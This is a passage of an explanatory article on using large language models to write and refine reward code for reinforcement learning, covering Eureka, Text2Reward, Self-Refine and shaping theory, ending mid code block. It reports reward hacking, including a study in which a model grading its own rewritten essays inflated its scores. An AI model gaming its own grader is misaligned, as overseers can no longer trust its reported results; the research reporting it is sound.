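# Refining and evolving reward code with large language models

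## What a reward function is and what the language model is asked to improve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a game, a simulated robot or a power grid. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Engineers usually write it by hand and find it hard to do. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% thought their rewards were sub-optimal.

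Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can also write code, to do part of the work of writing reward functions. The model reads a description of the task and writes a reward function as code. A computer trains an agent with that function, and the model reads a report on the training and writes a new version. The results of this loop depend on how "better" is defined, which is not obvious.

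### Agent, policy and reward code

At each time step the environment is in some state, for example the angles of a robot's joints and the position of the cup it is reaching for. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. This set-up is called a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a trained rule that is now nearly always a neural network. Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away adds about 0.37 to the current return.

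The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It lets the current policy act for a while, works out which actions led to a higher return than expected, and makes those actions more probable. It also limits each update, so that once an action's probability has shifted by a set proportion, often 20%, shifting it further doesn't improve the training objective. This keeps one unrepresentative batch of experience from ruining the policy. PPO can only reinforce behaviour the agent has already tried, which is why the choice of reward matters.

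*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid. The environment's own reward is sparse, meaning that it gives a reward only at the goal. An untrained agent moving at random rarely gets there, and after 3,000 attempts PPO agents trained on the sparse reward succeeded 2.3% of the time. A shaped reward also rewards intermediate progress. With a hand-written shaped reward, the same algorithm succeeded 100% of the time.

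In the interface that Wang and colleagues offer the language model, a shaped reward for this task could look like this (with the field values simplified):

```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    bonus = 0.0
    if info["carrying"] == "key" and not state.get("had_key"):
        bonus += 0.2                 # once, for picking up the key
        state["had_key"] = True
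    if "door opened" in info["event_text"] and not state.get("door_open"):
        bonus += 0.2                 # once, for opening the door
        state["door_open"] = True
    return reward + bonus, state
```

This is reward code, a reward function written as an executable program that returns a number at each time step. The variable `reward` holds the environment's sparse reward, so a function that returned it unchanged would give only the sparse reward. The `state` dictionary lasts for one attempt and ensures that each bonus is given only once. Small mistakes in the code can have large effects. One function that the language model wrote for the same task gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps added up to 1 point, five times the bonus for the key. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time. Getting a high reward without doing the intended task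 is called reward hacking.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of a reward into a search problem, and the field still uses a version of their definition. It has four ingredients:

- M, the world model: the states, the actions and the rule by which actions change states, with the reward left blank.
- 𝓡, the space of reward functions that the search may consider.
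- A_M, a learning algorithm that takes a reward function R, trains on it in M and returns a policy.
- F, the fitness function: the measure, such as success rate, that scores a trained policy.

The goal is to find

R* = argmax_{R ∈ 𝓡} F(A_M(R)),

that is, the reward function whose trained policy scores highest. Ma and colleagues add that R must be program code and that the task arrives as a sentence of text. The searcher may submit a policy to F and read off its score, but has no other access to F.

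One reason not to train directly on F is that it is sparse. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) gives a more general one, that a different reward can compensate for the weaknesses of a particular learner. In one experiment, a simulated bird hunts for worms in three corridors and cannot see a worm until it stands on the same square. When the bird was rewarded only for eating worms, which was exactly what its designers wanted, it ate fewer than one per 100,000 time steps, far worse than moving at random. The best reward found by search put most of its weight on actions the bird had not tried recently, and the catch rose to about 7 worms per 100 steps. A bird that could keep track of where it had already looked caught about 11. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a few moves ahead, and the advantage of a special reward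 disappeared once the planning horizon was long enough. R* therefore depends on A_M as well as on the task, and reward code that suits one algorithm and its settings may do badly with another.

The formula contains one optimisation inside another. The inner loop trains a policy on one fixed reward function, and the outer loop searches over reward functions. The language model works only in the outer loop, where it writes candidate reward code to be scored and never picks the agent's actions.

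PPO can use gradients to improve a policy because the network's output changes smoothly with its weights, and the gradient shows which way to move them. The outer loop can't do this because a reward program is text, and there is no derivative for adding an `if` or replacing a distance with a speed. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) did develop a gradient method for rewards, but the method relies on knowledge of the agent's structure and adjusts only numbers. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) finds problems with each of the standard substitutes for a gradient. Adjusting a program's constants doesn't change its structure, evolution strategies sample from a continuous space while the space of programs is discrete, and fitting a statistical model to predict scores would take many full training runs.

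The outer loop proposes a candidate reward function, trains a policy with it and looks at the result. Li and colleagues estimate that in robotics and power-grid control, one candidate takes hours and a whole search takes hundreds of hours. The score is also noisy. Training starts from a random state, the seed, and runs that differ only in seed can end very differently, yet Li and colleagues can manage only one training run per candidate.

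### Reward, fitness and intent

Papers in this area use the word "reward" loosely. Some call the fitness function, F, the ground-truth reward, the objective reward or the task metric, and in Ma and colleagues' experiments it is the same function as the sparse reward. It helps to distinguish what the policy optimises, what the search optimises and what the designer wants.

| | In the key-and-door task | What maximises it |
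|---|---|---|
| Reward R | The goal reward plus the bonuses, one number per time step | PPO, in the inner loop |
| Fitness F | The share of attempts that end at the goal, one number per trained policy | The search, in the outer loop |
| Intent | The agent should fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal | Nothing directly |

The circling agent had a high R but a low F, so an outer loop that measures F would discard that candidate. A policy that has a high F but does not do what the designer meant is harder to deal with, because the outer loop keeps the reward code that produced it. In a grid world, fitness and intent nearly coincide. For a humanoid robot that should run, a fitness function that measures only speed ignores whether the gait is safe or easy on the machine. Ma and colleagues concede that F may not fully match human intent and that many open-ended tasks have no F. Over-optimisation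 arises from this gap between fitness and intent, when the search keeps raising a measure after what it stands for has stopped improving.

### Potential-based shaping

There is one family of shaped rewards that cannot mislead an agent about its goal, provided the original reward was right. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign to every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be read as a guess at how promising the state is. On each move from s to s′ the agent receives, on top of the original reward, the bonus

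F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

(This F is the traditional letter and is unrelated to fitness.) The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back.

The guarantee follows from adding up the discounted bonuses over an episode. The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by one step, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its last term cancels the first term of the previous bonus. The cancelling continues until only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, where T is the last step. If the final state has potential zero, this sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best.

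Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, describes a well-known example in which a simulated bicycle received bonuses for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles. When the bonuses are based on a potential, a loop back to the same place earns no net bonus.

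The reward code above is close to this form but does not match it. Suppose Φ is 0.2 once the agent has picked up the key and 0 before. With γ = 0.99, the correct shaping term is a bonus of 0.198 at the pick-up, a penalty of 0.002 on every later step, and a penalty of 0.2 when the episode ends. The code adds 0.2 at the pick-up and never subtracts anything. Wang and colleagues describe such one-time bonuses as approximations to potential-based shaping, with no guarantee. The 0.02 for every forward step does not approximate it, because it favours long episodes over short ones. A language model can write either kind of reward, since free-form code may return any function of the variables it can read.

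Requiring every candidate to have the potential-based form would guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but not that an agent finds it quickly. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms, a learner given these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its initial estimates of future return. The worm-hunting bird's best reward helped because it changed what was worth doing, which potential-based bonuses cannot do. Free-form reward code can make such changes, but the theorem no longer applies, so the only remaining check is to train the policy and measure its fitness.

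### Reward search before 2023

The early searches were small. Singh and colleagues built a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted the time steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions of hunger and thirst, one by one. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. This amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, which is not part of the fitness function. When a reward function made relief from thirst too attractive, the agent drank enough but ate too little.

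Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with genetic programming, which keeps a set of programs, scores them, and breeds new ones from the high scorers by random edits and recombination. In the same grid with the same two inputs, the evolved programs beat the best reward from the exhaustive search because they could use values between its preset ones. Adding the agent's position as an input helped slightly more, and adding up to four meaningless random inputs barely slowed the search. The size of the overall gain is less clear. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, recommend the method for changing environments, families of environments and agents with short lives. According to a note in W. Langdon's bibliography of the field, the improvement is slight when the environment stays fixed.

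In narrower work around 2019, called AutoRL, a person fixed the form of the reward and an evolutionary algorithm tuned its parameters. Ma and colleagues also put Niekum's work in this group, but by his own account his system searched over whole programs. Neither approach used a description of the task in words, since genetic programming edits code at random and parameter tuning only adjusts the parameters it is given.

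Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, supplied the words and kept the template. Their starting point is that people describe outcomes ("stand up") and not motor torques, and that a reward is a description of outcomes. In their system the reward always has the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)).

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from a target ψᵢ, such as a body height. The function nᵢ turns that distance into a penalty, and wᵢ is the penalty's weight. People wrote the list of terms in advance. One call to GPT-4 turns the user's request into a fixed-format description of the motion, and a second call turns that description into code that sets the targets and weights.

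The system does not train a policy. A planner simulates a short way ahead, picks the actions with the highest total reward, carries out the first of them and plans again, so the user sees the result at once. Across 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a robot hand, the system reliably solved 90%, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the language model called ready-made movement skills. Yu and colleagues chose both the tasks and the baseline's skills, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. A person served as the outer loop, watching the robot and typing corrections. Later in 2023, Eureka dropped the template and used a fitness function instead of a person to evaluate the robot's behavior.

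## Improving one reward function at a time from written feedback

The simplest outer loop keeps a single chain of versions. The language model writes one candidate, receives one piece of feedback on it and writes one replacement, which becomes the next candidate. If R_k is version k of the reward code and f_k is the feedback on it, then

R_{k+1} = LLM(task, R₀, f₀, …, R_k, f_k).

The value of each rewrite depends heavily on where the feedback f comes from. It can come from a training run or from a person who has watched the trained robot. In the text-generation work where this pattern originated, the language model produced the feedback by reading its own draft.

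### Generate, criticise, rewrite

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one language model in three roles, with no extra training. Each role has its own prompt with a few worked examples.

- The generation prompt shows inputs with good outputs. The model reads the task x and writes a first draft, y₀.
- The feedback prompt shows outputs with criticisms of them. The model reads x and its latest draft y_t and writes feedback.
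- The refinement prompt shows outputs, criticisms and improved outputs. The model reads the task with all earlier drafts and feedback and writes y_{t+1}.

The model alternates between feedback and refinement until it reaches a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or writes a stop signal, such as a score, into its own feedback. The last draft is the output.

The examples steer the model towards criticising a particular phrase and suggesting a particular change. In one case, the draft program adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and the formula N(N+1)/2 could replace it, and the rewrite uses the formula. Madaan and colleagues also tried generic feedback ("improve the efficiency of the code") and no feedback at all. On sentiment reversal, where the model rewrites a review to express the opposite opinion, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with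 specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The differences were small when the task was to make programs faster, with scores of 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively, compared with 23.9 for the first draft.

Averaged over seven tasks, the loop raised scores by about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 on dialogue responses, and from 15 to 45 on writing sentences that had to include 20 to 30 given concepts. Most of the gain came in the early rounds. On the sentence task, the average over three models was 29.0 for the first draft, then 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over the next three rounds. Several of the largest gains are on tasks with no right answer, where scores are based on the preferences of human judges or GPT-4.

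On school mathematics problems, which have right answers, the loop added between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback reported no problems with its own solution in 94% of cases. The model could often fix a wrong answer when an outside source flagged it, and the gain then exceeded 5 points.

### Feedback from a training run

Reward code resembles the mathematics more than the dialogue, because a reward function can read sensibly and still fail. The text of the program doesn't show how a learning algorithm will respond to it. A reward loop therefore replaces the feedback prompt with a report on a training run. This makes each round far slower, but it gives the model facts it could not have produced by rereading its code. The report describes a robot's behaviour, so the model still has to work out which line of the program caused it.

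*Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write the reward function. The prompt describes the robot, the task and the variables the reward may use. It forbids unknown quantities such as desired joint positions and contains no example rewards. GPT-4 usually returns a weighted sum of terms, and the initial weights are often poor. PPO then trains a policy with this reward, and the system runs the trained policy 100 times from random starting states.

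The report sent back to GPT-4 begins with a verdict, "good" or "bad". It then lists the average reward and episode length, whether training converged, task measures such as speed in each direction, and the success rate. If the success rate exceeds 95%, the verdict is "good" and the loop ends. Otherwise GPT-4 rewrites the function, at most five times.

A person has to define success beforehand. For a four-legged robot that should run straight ahead, Song and colleagues required a speed of at least 2 metres per second from 0.8 seconds until the run ended at 5 seconds, less than 2 metres of sideways drift and a body height of at least half a metre. GPT-4's first reward had four components and gave balance too much weight, so the robot stayed upright but moved slowly and succeeded 10% of the time. The first rewrite gave forward speed more weight, adjusted the drift penalty and added a penalty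 for large actions, a quantity the report had listed. Success rose to 90%, though the robot still moved violently. GPT-4 then increased the penalties for large actions and drift, and success rose to 98%.

| Robot and task | First version | Final version | Human-written reward | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: catch a ball | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Arm: balance a ball | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0 |
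| Arm: push a ball into a hole | 0% | 93% | 95% | 5 |
| Four-legged: hold a set speed | 0% | 96% | 92% | 3 |
| Four-legged: run | 10% | 98% | 95% | 2 |
| Four-legged: walk to a target | 0% | 85% | 80% | 5 |
| Drone: hover | 0% | 98% | 92% | 2 |
| Drone: cross a wind field | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Drone: hold a set speed | 0% | 99% | 91% | 3 |

The rise from first to final version is far too large to be noise. The comparison with human-written rewards is less certain. The method falls short of the human reward on ball pushing, although Song and colleagues write that it matches or beats the human reward on every task. With 100 attempts per policy, a success rate near 95% has a standard error of about 2 points, so several of the gaps mean little even before accounting for differences between seeds. However, they tuned the learning settings for the human reward, which puts the generated rewards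 at a disadvantage.

The experiment also does not test having GPT-4 write several functions from scratch and keep the best, so it cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts. Later work on diagnostic feedback added such controls. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the iterative rewriting but tried to cut the repeated training.

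For qualities that numerical reports miss, such as a robot's gait, Song and colleagues expect to need comments from a person.

### A better first draft

Text2Reward, by Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, takes such comments. It also puts far more work into the first version, which matters in a chain because every later version descends from it. GPT-4 receives the environment as a set of Python classes, in roughly this form (much shortened):

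```python
class BaseEnv:
    self.cubeA : RigidObject
    self.robot : PandaRobot

class PandaRobot:
    self.ee_pose : ObjectPose         # where the gripper is
    def check_grasp(self, obj) -> bool
```

The classes list what is in the environment, the type of each quantity and the functions the reward may call. This format is shorter than a flat list of variables, and language models have seen a lot of Python in training. The prompt also includes some expert knowledge. It lists the usual parts of a reward for handling objects (the gripper's distance to the object, the object's distance to its goal, a penalty for large actions), names useful mathematical functions and recommends giving reward in stages with nested `if` statements.

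In the few-shot version, the system adds an example to the prompt, which the zero-shot version omits. It keeps a library of instructions paired with reward code known to work, converts each instruction into a vector that represents its meaning, and retrieves the pair whose instruction is closest to the new one. When testing a task, Xie and colleagues removed the expert's code for that task from the library.

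The system then runs the code and returns any error message to GPT-4 for repair. In a hand check of 100 functions from each setting, 13% of the zero-shot functions and 10% of the few-shot ones contained an error. The most common error was using an attribute from a different class. Repair brought the error rate from about 10% to near zero. Error messages are the easiest outside feedback to obtain, since the Python interpreter takes seconds and reliably detects whether a program runs, but they don't show whether an agent will learn anything from the program.

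Xie and colleagues tested generated rewards by training policies on 17 tasks for simulated robot arms, ten from the benchmark MetaWorld and seven from ManiSkill2. They tuned the learning settings for the expert-written rewards and used the same settings for the generated ones. On 13 of the 17 tasks, policies trained on rewards generated without human feedback matched or beat those trained on the expert rewards in success rate and speed of learning. The researchers also tested six movements of two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". They had no expert rewards for these movements, so they watched 100 attempts at each and judged success themselves. Success rates ranged from 94% to 100%.

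Dividing the reward into stages explains part of the result. Zero-shot code tends to add up all its terms at every moment, while few-shot code separates approaching, grasping and lifting. Xie and colleagues removed the `if` statements from the expert rewards and kept only a sum of terms, the form that Yu and colleagues' template imposes. These summed rewards did about as well as zero-shot code on three easy ManiSkill2 tasks and failed on three harder ones.

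The few-shot results deserve some caution because the retrieved example can be very close to the answer. On the task of picking up a cube and moving it to a goal, the few-shot reward did better than the expert's, and Xie and colleagues credit GPT-4 with tuning the weights. But the few-shot reward's bonuses of 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp are the same as those in the expert reward for a similar task, lifting a cube. The few-shot reward for lifting also has the same 5 and 1 as the expert reward for picking and moving. GPT-4 very probably copied the weights from the retrieved example in both cases. This is a reasonable way to write a reward, but it depends on an expert having already written one for a similar task.

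In one task, opening a cabinet door, the agent learned faster with the few-shot reward than with the expert's because the few-shot reward left out the last stage, in which the door should come to rest. The agent also finished the task in a slightly different way.

### Comments from a person who has watched the robot

After each training run, the user of Text2Reward sees videos of the robot and a learning curve, but not the code. The user then describes in writing what the robot does and suggests an improvement. GPT-4 uses this feedback and the previous code to write a new version.

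Xie and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, a four-legged robot was instructed to lie down, but not which way up. The trained robot lay the wrong way up. After a comment about its torso, the next policy did what the user wanted. A success rate would have revealed the problem only if someone had already defined success by the robot's orientation.

The other task is to place cube A on cube B and let go. At each time step, GPT-4's first reward function gave 5 points if cube A rested on cube B and the gripper was not holding it. Otherwise, it gave up to 1 point for having the gripper near cube A and 1 point for holding it. While the gripper held the cube, it also gave up to 1 point for bringing the cube near its place. The trained robot put the cube in position but never released it. The user described this and wrote that the robot should release the cube after stacking it.

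In the rewrite, a cube at rest in the right place earns 5 points even if the gripper still holds it, and another 5 once the gripper has let go. A new penalty subtracts 3 points for holding a cube that is already in place. Working through both versions gives approximately these rewards per time step:

| State | First version | After the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Holding cube A, 20 cm from its place | 2.2 | 2.2 |
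| Holding cube A in place, still moving | 3 | 0 |
| Holding cube A in place, at rest | 3 | 5 |
| Cube A in place, at rest and released | 5 | 10 |

The first version already gave the highest reward for releasing the cube, so its goal was right. The problem was probably that the agent had trouble learning to do it. A clumsy release that knocks the cube off leaves at most 1 point per step, so experimenting with its grip is risky for an agent that already gets a steady 3. The rewritten version raises the benefit of letting go from 2 points to 5.

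After the second training run, the robot succeeded only some of the time, and the user asked for a "denser reward". GPT-4 added several terms, not all of them sensible. One seems to add 3 points when the gripper is open, but it is in a branch that runs only while the gripper holds the cube, so it can only subtract 3. Another rewards moving an empty gripper towards cube B when cube A is somewhere else.

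Over the two rounds, the success rate still rose from zero to nearly one when the chain began with few-shot code, but chains that began with zero-shot code improved less. Each line in this comparison averages three samples, and Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves. They argue that people without programming skills could do the same. Anyone could write "The robot should release the cube", but few people outside reinforcement learning would think of "write denser reward".

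### When the model grades its own work

Letting a language model judge its own output can save the expense of human feedback and training runs. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to the grades when it does. They had a language model act as both judge and author on 23 college application essays written by people. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, added an overall score and wrote suggestions. The author then used this feedback to rewrite the essay. Five rounds produced a series of six essays, including the original. Both roles used the same written scoring guide and the same model, which was GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in the other.

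The true score came from 23 human annotators with a background in the humanities, who used the same guide. Three of them graded each essay, and none saw two essays from the same series. Pan and colleagues also had the same model grade each essay without access to the earlier conversation. This "offline" judge had no influence on the rewriting, so its scores show whether a language model is simply a lenient marker.

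With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators' and stayed high, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the annotators', so GPT-3.5 could grade these essays roughly as people did, and its scores were inflated only when it graded inside the loop. Among the separate criteria, only conventions improved steadily according to both the judge and the annotators. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or got worse.

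Pan and colleagues then gave the judge and the author either one or three previous rounds of history each, which made four combinations and 92 series of essays per model. When both roles had the same history, the scores diverged, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role had one round and the other had three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The length of the history cannot explain this, because the mismatched pairs had more text in total than the pair with one round each. Pan and colleagues hypothesize that two copies of a model with the same context misread the scoring guide in the same way, so the author drifts towards essays that the judge overrates. They did not test this directly by pairing two different models.

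GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but less, and the scores humans gave them rose in the later rounds. The study covers one subjective task and two models that are now old, but the mechanism requires no training, because only the model's input text changes between rounds. Song and colleagues' loop is protected from this failure because a simulator computes the success rate, but a loop in which the language model also grades the robot's behaviour would be vulnerable to it.

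### Self-correction without outside feedback since 2025

Newer models write long chains of reasoning and often check their work along the way, so the results of 2023 and 2024 might be out of date. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if the grader, GPT-4.1, finds that it meets them all. Over up to five turns, the models' pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points when they had to find their own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4% when it was told which requirements it had missed.

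Such feedback is unusually generous because it reveals the grading criteria. In a further test, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist but wasn't told which items it had failed. It scored 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without the checklist, so it could find and fix most of its faults when it knew what a good answer had to contain. In another test, models told about half of the requirements fixed those parts but made little progress on the rest.

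*FinLFQA* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse on long financial questions after refining on its own feedback than with a single answer. Feedback from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model helped a 3-billion-parameter one improve, but not a 1-billion-parameter one.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for self-correction. On logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on average across five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check, and the models changed correct answers to wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, the same Claude model corrected 12.75% of the answers but made 13.25% wrong, so its score fell slightly.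 Across the parts of that benchmark, self-correction helped more where answers were easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This figure is only indicative, because two other language models rated how easy the answers were to check.

Stronger models are not clearly better at correcting themselves. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) finds that self-correction methods help on complex reasoning but add little to reasoning models and take much longer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on a set of mathematics problems, while the more accurate DeepSeek corrected only 16.7%, and proposes that strong models make deeper errors. But DeepSeek solved 94% of the 500 problems, so its rate represents about 5 corrections out of 30 errors, which is weak evidence for that explanation. There is also evidence that models treat their own text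 differently from text written by others. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Tsui (2025) calls the gap between correcting one's own errors and correcting external ones a "blind spot" and attributes it to a shortage of corrections in the training data. Adding the word "Wait" restored some of the missing ability.

As of 2026, a model's criticism of its own work is useful when the model can check the answer against explicit conditions, and unreliable otherwise. Stav and colleagues did not test code, so applying this to reward functions is an inference. A model can probably check whether a reward function uses only the permitted variables or gives a penalty the right sign, but it has no comparable way to check that an agent trained on it will learn to release a cube.

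Revising an answer can make it worse. In a word-association game, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. This is a particular danger in a single chain of rewrites, such as Song and colleagues' loop, which accepts the last reward function even if an earlier one trained a better policy.

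## Eureka: mutating the best reward function with training statistics

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues released in October 2023, reduces the risk of a bad rewrite by trying many versions at once. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and PPO trains a policy on each. Only the function whose policy has the highest fitness goes back to GPT-4 for revision, along with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training.

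### The algorithm

GPT-4 starts with a description of the task, such as "to make the ant run forward as fast as possible", and part of the environment's source code. A script copies the code that computes the agent's observations. This code names the variables a reward may use and shows how the simulator calculates them. The script leaves out the rest of the source code, which would take more compute to process and might not fit in the prompt. In the main experiments, the prompts never include the human-written reward.

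Unlike Text2Reward, Eureka uses no expert advice about stages and no library of worked examples. Its tips apply to any task. One suggestion is to pass a reward component through an exponential to keep it within a fixed range. Each component transformed this way must have its own "temperature", a number that sets how steeply the exponential rises or falls. The function must return each component as well as the total, because the feedback depends on the components.

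The search then proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers the same prompt 16 times, and each answer is a candidate reward function.
2. PPO trains one policy on each candidate that runs.
3. The fitness function F scores each policy, and the system picks the candidate with the highest score.
4. A program writes a reward reflection, which is a text summary of how the reward components and the fitness changed while the winner's policy was training.
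5. GPT-4 receives the winner, its reflection and a request for an improved function, and writes 16 new candidates.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for five rounds. If R_{n,k} is candidate k in round n and B_n is the winner of that round, then

B_n = argmax_k F(A_M(R_{n,k})),

R_{n+1,k} ~ LLM(task, M, B_n, reflection on B_n).

The symbol ~ means that the 16 candidates are independent random draws. A search of five rounds produces 80 candidates, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so one task could take up to 400 training runs. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors. This speed depends on Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors and can make training up to 1,000 times faster.

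Each round revises the winner of the previous round, even if an earlier winner scored higher. The system also keeps the best candidate from all rounds and returns it at the end, so a bad round can't replace a better result. GPT-4 receives only the latest winner and its reflection, so it may retry an idea that failed two rounds earlier. *Eureka* calls its search evolutionary, but *REvolve* (2024) classes it as greedy because it uses mutation without crossover and keeps a single parent.

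### Why 16 candidates

If each candidate runs without error with probability q, then all K candidates fail with probability (1 − q)^K, which shrinks exponentially as K grows.

| Chance that one candidate runs | All fail, K = 1 | All fail, K = 4 | All fail, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 19% |
| 25% | 75% | 32% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |

In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 candidates ran. They don't report how often a single candidate fails. At Text2Reward's error rate of up to 13%, the chance that three candidates all fail would be about 0.2%. Eureka's error rate may well be higher, because its code must also be valid TorchScript, a restricted form of Python.

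The larger benefit of a batch is probably that it lets Eureka choose among functions that all run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports one round of Eureka with eight candidates on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. All eight ran, but the success rates of the trained policies ranged from 89% to 0%. A single chain would have continued from whichever function GPT-4 wrote first. A batch also makes improvement on the current best more likely. If each candidate has a 5% chance of beating it, a batch of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one that does.

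Independently sampled reward functions can still resemble one another. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that batches often contain redundant candidates, and Eureka uses a full training run to evaluate each one.

### What the reward reflection contains

The reflection lists the average value of each reward component at about ten points in training, followed by its highest, mean and lowest values. It gives the same figures for fitness and for the length of the attempts.

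An example from Ma and colleagues shows why the fitness alone would not be enough. Two simulated hands must hold a kettle and a bucket and bring the kettle's spout to the bucket. In this experiment the search began with the human-written reward, which subtracts the distance between each hand's fingertips and the handle it should hold, and adds a pouring term. The training run produced these values:

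| | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right hand's distance (summed over fingertips) | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Left hand's distance (summed over fingertips) | 1.47 | 0.85 |
| Pouring term | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Successes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fitness was zero at all ten checkpoints, which could result from a failure of any of the three terms. The individual components show that both hands learned to approach the handles, but the agent gained almost no reward from pouring.

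The reason is in the code. The pouring term switched on only when the summed fingertip distance was below 0.7 for each hand, and the left hand's average was above that. The term was 0.5 − 2d, where d is the distance from the spout to the bucket's handle. When d was more than 25 cm, the term was negative, so the robot lost reward by getting both hands into position. GPT-4 changed the term to 5(1 − 2d), which is positive up to 50 cm. It also weakened the penalties for the hands' distance, which fall from 1.27 to about 0.29 at the values in the last column. The success rate was 11% with the human reward and 91% with the new one. GPT-4 fixed the problem without describing it correctly. Its explanation mentions only that the pouring term was small and success near zero, and its rewrite keeps the 0.7 limit.

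The mutation prompt adds rules for reading the statistics. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes during training, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it to a suitable range. In a search for a reward to make a humanoid robot run, the speed component rose from about 1 to over 200 while the posture component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 raised the temperature of both, which for the same motion would bring speed to about 2.9 and posture to about 1.1, and added a penalty for energy use. The fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

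These rules can mislead. In another example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and a new target appears each time it succeeds. The rotation component stayed near 0.34 for most of training, although the number of consecutive targets reached rose from 0.83 to 8.83. By the prompt's rule, PPO was failing to optimise this component, but a hand that turns objects faster also gets new targets sooner, so its average distance from the target need not shrink. GPT-4 judged the component adequate and kept it.

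### Three kinds of edit in one reward function

Ma and colleagues illustrate the edits with a reward for this object-turning task, in which the robot is a simulated Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand. Slightly simplified, the function changed like this:

```python
# before
rotation = exp(-20 * rot_diff)
distance = min_distance
total    = rotation + distance

# after
rotation = exp(-30 * rot_diff)
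distance = clamp(exp(-10 * min_distance), 0, 1)
spin     = where(speed > 0.5, exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5)), 0)
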